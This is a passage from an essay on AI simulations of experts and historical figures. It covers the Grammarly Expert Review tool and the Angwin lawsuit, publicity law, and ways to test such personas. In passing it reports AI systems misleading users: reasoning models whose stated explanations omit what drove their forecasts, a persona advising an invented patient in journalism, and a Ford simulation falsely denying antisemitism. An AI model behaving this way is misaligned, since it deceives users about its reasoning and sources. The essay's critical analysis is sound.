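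*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not reliably change how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

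The two results may be compatible. The medical study measured what people thought of some advice, while the policy study measured whether an argument had changed their minds. A person can think less of a source and still find its argument persuasive. Neither study used a famous name, so how much trust the name "Darwin" adds is still unknown. A direct test would be to show people the same answers, half of them wrong, attributed to an AI assistant, an expert biologist or Charles Darwin, and count how many wrong answers they accepted under each attribution.

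### What entitles an expert to be believed

Trusting a name makes sense if the name is evidence that the answer is right. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree, including each expert's arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. People also rely on experts having to answer for bad advice.

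An expert's track record doesn't carry over to a simulation of that expert, which needs a record of its own. Warren Buffett's returns came from his decisions, and a simulated Buffett made none of them. Most of Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied, but a badly built copy can easily be less accurate.

Reasons transfer better, because a reader can check an argument without trusting whoever makes it. For example, counts of 88 and 37 fit a three-to-one ratio whoever points it out. But a reader who can check the argument has little need for the expert's name. The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its answer. In one case, reasoning models left later events out of their explanations even though those events influenced their forecasts.

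A simulation doesn't take on the expert's accountability for advice. A physician whose advice goes wrong may have to explain it, and may lose patients, a licence or a lawsuit. A simulation can produce an apology, but it faces none of these consequences. Only the people who build, sell or use it can be held to account, and the expert it simulates may suffer for advice they never gave.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

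That happened to hundreds of writers in 2025 and 2026. Grammarly, a program that corrects people's writing, has 40 million users a day by its own account. In August 2025 the company behind it, now called Superhuman, gave paying customers a tool named Expert Review. A legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what those customers saw:

1. The tool announced that it was reading the customer's text and finding experts to review it.
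2. It said it was applying ideas from a particular person, such as the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, and summarised that person's career.
3. Short comments appeared under the person's name next to passages of the text, for example "Sharpen the opening".
4. A click on a comment opened a fuller suggestion, which the tool described as "inspired" by the person.
5. Another click pasted sample wording into the document.

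Angwin (2026) points out in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the comments looked like the ones colleagues leave in a shared document. The names also had check marks beside them. Nilay Patel, who edits The Verge and was one of the "experts", told Superhuman's chief executive that the marks made the names look official, according to Futurism's *Called Out*. A disclaimer said that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement, but Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* reports that it was a few hundred words down a support page.

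The living "experts" included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Julie Brill, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The dead included the feminist author bell hooks. Hiltzik (2026) reports in *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors in a fury* that they also included the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Strunk Jr., the grammarian behind *The Elements of Style*, who died in 1946. The software selected which experts to offer. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, who pasted in many of her own articles but never got the software to offer a simulation of her.

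Much of the advice could have come from anybody, and some of it was bad. One customer's draft was a news article about hospital websites that passed sensitive health information to Facebook. Under Angwin's name, Grammarly suggested opening it with an invented, chronically ill patient called Laura who was booking an appointment. Making up a patient is one of the worst offences in journalism, so the advice was wrong, and it was also nothing like what a reporter with 25 years of investigative experience would say.

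It is unclear how much of Angwin's writing the tool used. Her complaint alleges that Grammarly analysed her work and drew conclusions from it. The company told Hiltzik that its data on experts came from other firms' language models, and that the tool picked people for their expertise in the topic. If the tool used nothing else, Expert Review was closer to persona prompting than to a simulation built from a person's record, and its comments were a general model's advice presented under an expert's name.

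Superhuman said in its defence that it had never claimed the experts took part. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the tool was meant to help users discover influential perspectives and to help experts build deeper relationships with their fans. A commenter on Language Log gave the wording some support, noting that people in film and television know "inspired by" is a weaker claim than "based on". In Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, calls the company's position "garbage" and says the company used scholars' names to make AI feedback feel more credible. The tool's design supports his view, because Grammarly could have offered the same comments without the names, which only gave customers a reason to believe them.

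The tool attracted little notice until Wired wrote about it in early March 2026, followed by The Verge and Platformer. Superhuman first offered to remove anyone who sent an e-mail, which did not help experts who had died. Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly* explains that there was no list of names to search, so writers had to sign up and wait to see whether the tool suggested them.

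On March 11 Superhuman announced that it was disabling the tool, and Mehrotra apologised. Angwin sued the same day. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the announcement came before the lawsuit, the tool had "very little usage", and the claims were without merit. He has since admitted on a podcast that it "was not a good feature", according to TechRadar's *'The feature was not a good feature'*, and the company plans a replacement. On the podcast, Patel asked Mehrotra three times how much Patel should be paid for the use of his name. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* reports that Mehrotra replied by talking about attribution.

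Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent. She is suing under New York and California laws against using a person's name commercially without permission, and says more than $5 million is at stake. Within a week, more than 100 writers had told her lawyer they wanted to join. Law360's page on *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026.

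### Whose name and whose mistake

Angwin relies on the right of publicity. Schneider (2026), a lawyer writing in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, distinguishes it from copyright, which protects what a person wrote. A company could license every book it trained a model on and still break the law by selling advice under an author's name. In New York, a company is liable if it uses a person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. California's courts weigh whether the product adds significant creative elements of its own. Most courts apply the law of the state where the named person lives, so one panel of simulated experts could fall under several states' laws.

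Schneider gives the example of a financial firm whose chatbot answers "as" a well-known market analyst without the analyst's consent. He thinks a disclaimer might not protect the firm, because courts look at the overall impression.

Two cases about voices suggest that judges will at least hear such claims. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), two voice actors sued a company, alleging that it had sold AI clones of their voices. Judge J. Paul Oetken let the New York publicity claims proceed and dismissed most of the federal ones, according to Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) in *AI Litigation Roundup*. In October 2026 a California judge ruled that Google must face a similar suit from the former radio host David Greene, as Berg (2026) reports in *Google Can't Dodge Ex-NPR Host's AI Voice Misuse Suit*.

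A way of thinking is harder to protect legally than a voice. The Language Log commenter argued that a business could lawfully edit documents by the rules in *The Elements of Style* without paying anyone, since Strunk and White never owned the rules. The same goes for a system that applies Buffett's published principles, but the company runs into legal trouble when it sells the result as Buffett's.

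Dead experts have much less protection. The New York statute that Angwin cites covers "any living person". In December 2025 the state extended a separate provision to digital replicas of dead performers, but this does little for experts who weren't performers. Angwin could also read the advice given under her name and object to it, while a simulation of Darwin can misrepresent him for years before a historian notices.

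Kaag has tried the alternative himself, spending 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind. Its chatbot quotes his commentary word for word in conversations with readers. Kaag consented to this under a contract, the company credits him, and readers get what he really said. But this approach works only for living experts who have time to record their commentary, and the recordings can't supply his judgement on a question he never considered.

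The right of publicity protects the expert, not a customer who follows bad advice. A reporter who had pasted Laura into a story would have had to answer to an editor and readers, and could hardly have blamed Angwin. The law is unsettled on whether such a customer could recover anything from the company. Ryan and colleagues describe *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which ChatGPT made false statements about a man. OpenAI won, partly because it had warned users about accuracy, but the person who read the statements knew they were false. After a user's suicide, a Florida court let product-liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, the site that hosts the Einstein chatbot. Neither case was about mistaken advice from a simulated expert.

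Ryan and colleagues see lawsuits shifting from the companies that develop models to the organisations that use them. A hospital or bank that offers its staff a simulated expert should therefore expect questions about what it tested beforehand and how it responded when someone reported an error.

### One voice for a disputed past

Historical figures can't correct what a simulation says in their name, and its users seldom know enough to do so. For example, a user might ask a simulated Thomas Jefferson whether he fathered the children of Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. Jefferson left no clear answer. Historians argued about it for generations, and most now accept that he did, partly because of DNA tests published in 1998. A historian can set out that evidence and say who still disagrees, but a chatbot that speaks as Jefferson has to confess, deny it or change the subject. Each of these responses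 presents an inference by historians as Jefferson's own testimony.

The same thing happens on less contentious subjects. Historians can only estimate whether Darwin would have accepted Mendel's paper, but a reader can't see that uncertainty when a simulated Darwin says "I confess I remain unpersuaded." The footnotes for the simulated Einstein on Ask Jewish Lives lead to one biography, so a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out whether another biographer saw him differently.

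Simulations also tend to soften unwelcome opinions. In early 2023, users of an app called Historical Figures shared a conversation in which its Henry Ford denied being antisemitic. The real Ford owned a newspaper that printed antisemitic articles for years. Safety training is a likely cause, since it discourages models from expressing antisemitic views. A pupil who asked this Ford about his views would have been left with a false belief and the impression that it came from the best possible source.

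A builder can reduce the damage by having the simulation step out of character. For example, it could give Jefferson's recorded words in the first person, then switch to a neutral voice to describe what historians infer and where they disagree. This makes the conversation less lifelike, which is a drawback for a museum.

### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe four roles that researchers hope AI will fill: an "oracle" that digests the literature, a "surrogate" that stands in for human participants, a "quant" that analyses data too large for people to handle, and an "arbiter" that judges papers. A simulated expert could fill several of these roles.

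They expect trust in such tools to produce three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand a subject deeply because they have access to something that explains it well. People make the same mistake about knowledge held by those around them.
- They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool.
- They may think the tool has no point of view, or has everyone's.

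The first illusion is a particular danger with a simulated expert. A student who spends an evening in easy conversation with a simulated Darwin can feel that she understands his theory of inheritance, when she has mainly followed a model's sentences. Trying to explain the theory without help would quickly show her how much she had learned.

The third illusion works differently with simulated experts. Everyone knows Darwin had a point of view, so his name on an answer is a useful warning of bias. But simulations tend to drift towards the views of the model they run on, and a user on guard against Darwin's biases may not think to look for the model's.

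Messeri and Crockett argue mostly from research on how people think and how scientific communities work, and they present a risk rather than a measured effect. Some measurements fit the second illusion. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics under study shrank by almost 5%. Many of those papers predate chatbots, so the narrowing probably has more to do with where data is plentiful than with trust in a fluent adviser.

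The contrary view is that scientists already manage well enough with fallible advisers. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views from four groups of researchers. Schulz and colleagues hold that working with a language model isn't fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Bender and colleagues reply that people overhype and misuse these models, and they prefer specialised tools that are easier to interpret. Marelli and colleagues want scientists to report openly what a model contributed. Botvinick and Gershman would let models help with the work but keep people deciding which questions science should pursue.

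If Schulz and colleagues are right, a simulated expert could widen inquiry. A biologist with no statistician nearby could ask a simulated one about a study design, and a student could hear an objection from outside her own school of thought. MirrorMind's developers used their copies this way to look for ideas a researcher would probably miss. A copy is comparable to a colleague as long as the user treats its objections as things to check. The comparison becomes less accurate over time, because scientists learn which colleagues to believe by watching how their advice turns out, and few people track a chatbot's advice that way.

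Botvinick and Gershman's division of labour would rule out using simulated experts to choose among research questions, which is their most attractive use. The tests of research taste give some support to this caution, since models' predictions of what particular researchers would do next still reflected the models' own preferences.

### Checks a user can make

The most informative check is to ask the simulation questions whose answers will become known on a certain date, record its answers, and count how many were right. The questions must concern events after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, because instructing a model to forget removes only part of what it knows. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested their simulated Federal Reserve this way, and its forecasts were wrong for both of the first two meetings they predicted in advance. Two meetings are too few to prove much, but a company that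 sells a simulated investor could have hundreds of dated forecasts within a year.

A simulated expert's score is most informative when compared with the score of the same model without the persona. Only the questions they answer differently can show which is more accurate. Suppose they answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20, and the simulated expert is right on 14 of those. A split at least that lopsided would occur about 12% of the time even if the persona made no difference. For a 15 to 5 split, the figure is about 4%. Researchers have made this comparison repeatedly. The Bank of Italy's personas made no real difference to accuracy, and expert roles helped or harmed depending on the model and the task. A user can try the comparison in a few minutes by asking a question with and without the persona.

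In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it supplied sources. For a simulated expert, the source link should lead to the expert's own words and give their date, since views change over time. Dennett's views on machines in the 1980s, for example, differed somewhat from those he held at the end of his life. Even then, a link can show that Darwin said something but can't show that he was right.

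A simulation should say so when the historical record doesn't answer a question. DeepConnect includes this instruction in its prompt, but models don't do it reliably. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no answer or lack essential information. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. The test used general models rather than simulations of people, and newer models may do better.

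A builder can run a version of this test on any copy by mixing questions the expert addressed with ones the expert never did, and counting how often the copy's answers point out which are which. A milder remedy is to word answers so that they reflect the model's uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

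Clear labels are the easiest safeguard to add, but the evidence so far suggests they are the weakest protection against error. In the policy experiment, nearly everyone believed the label, and the message persuaded them just the same. Labels are still worth having because people are entitled to know that Julia Angwin hasn't read their draft. They should learn this before the first comment appears, without having to click. A label on each answer might do more than a general notice. Under a reply about Mendel, it could read: "Darwin never commented on this paper. A language model wrote this answer from his letters about other plant hybrids."
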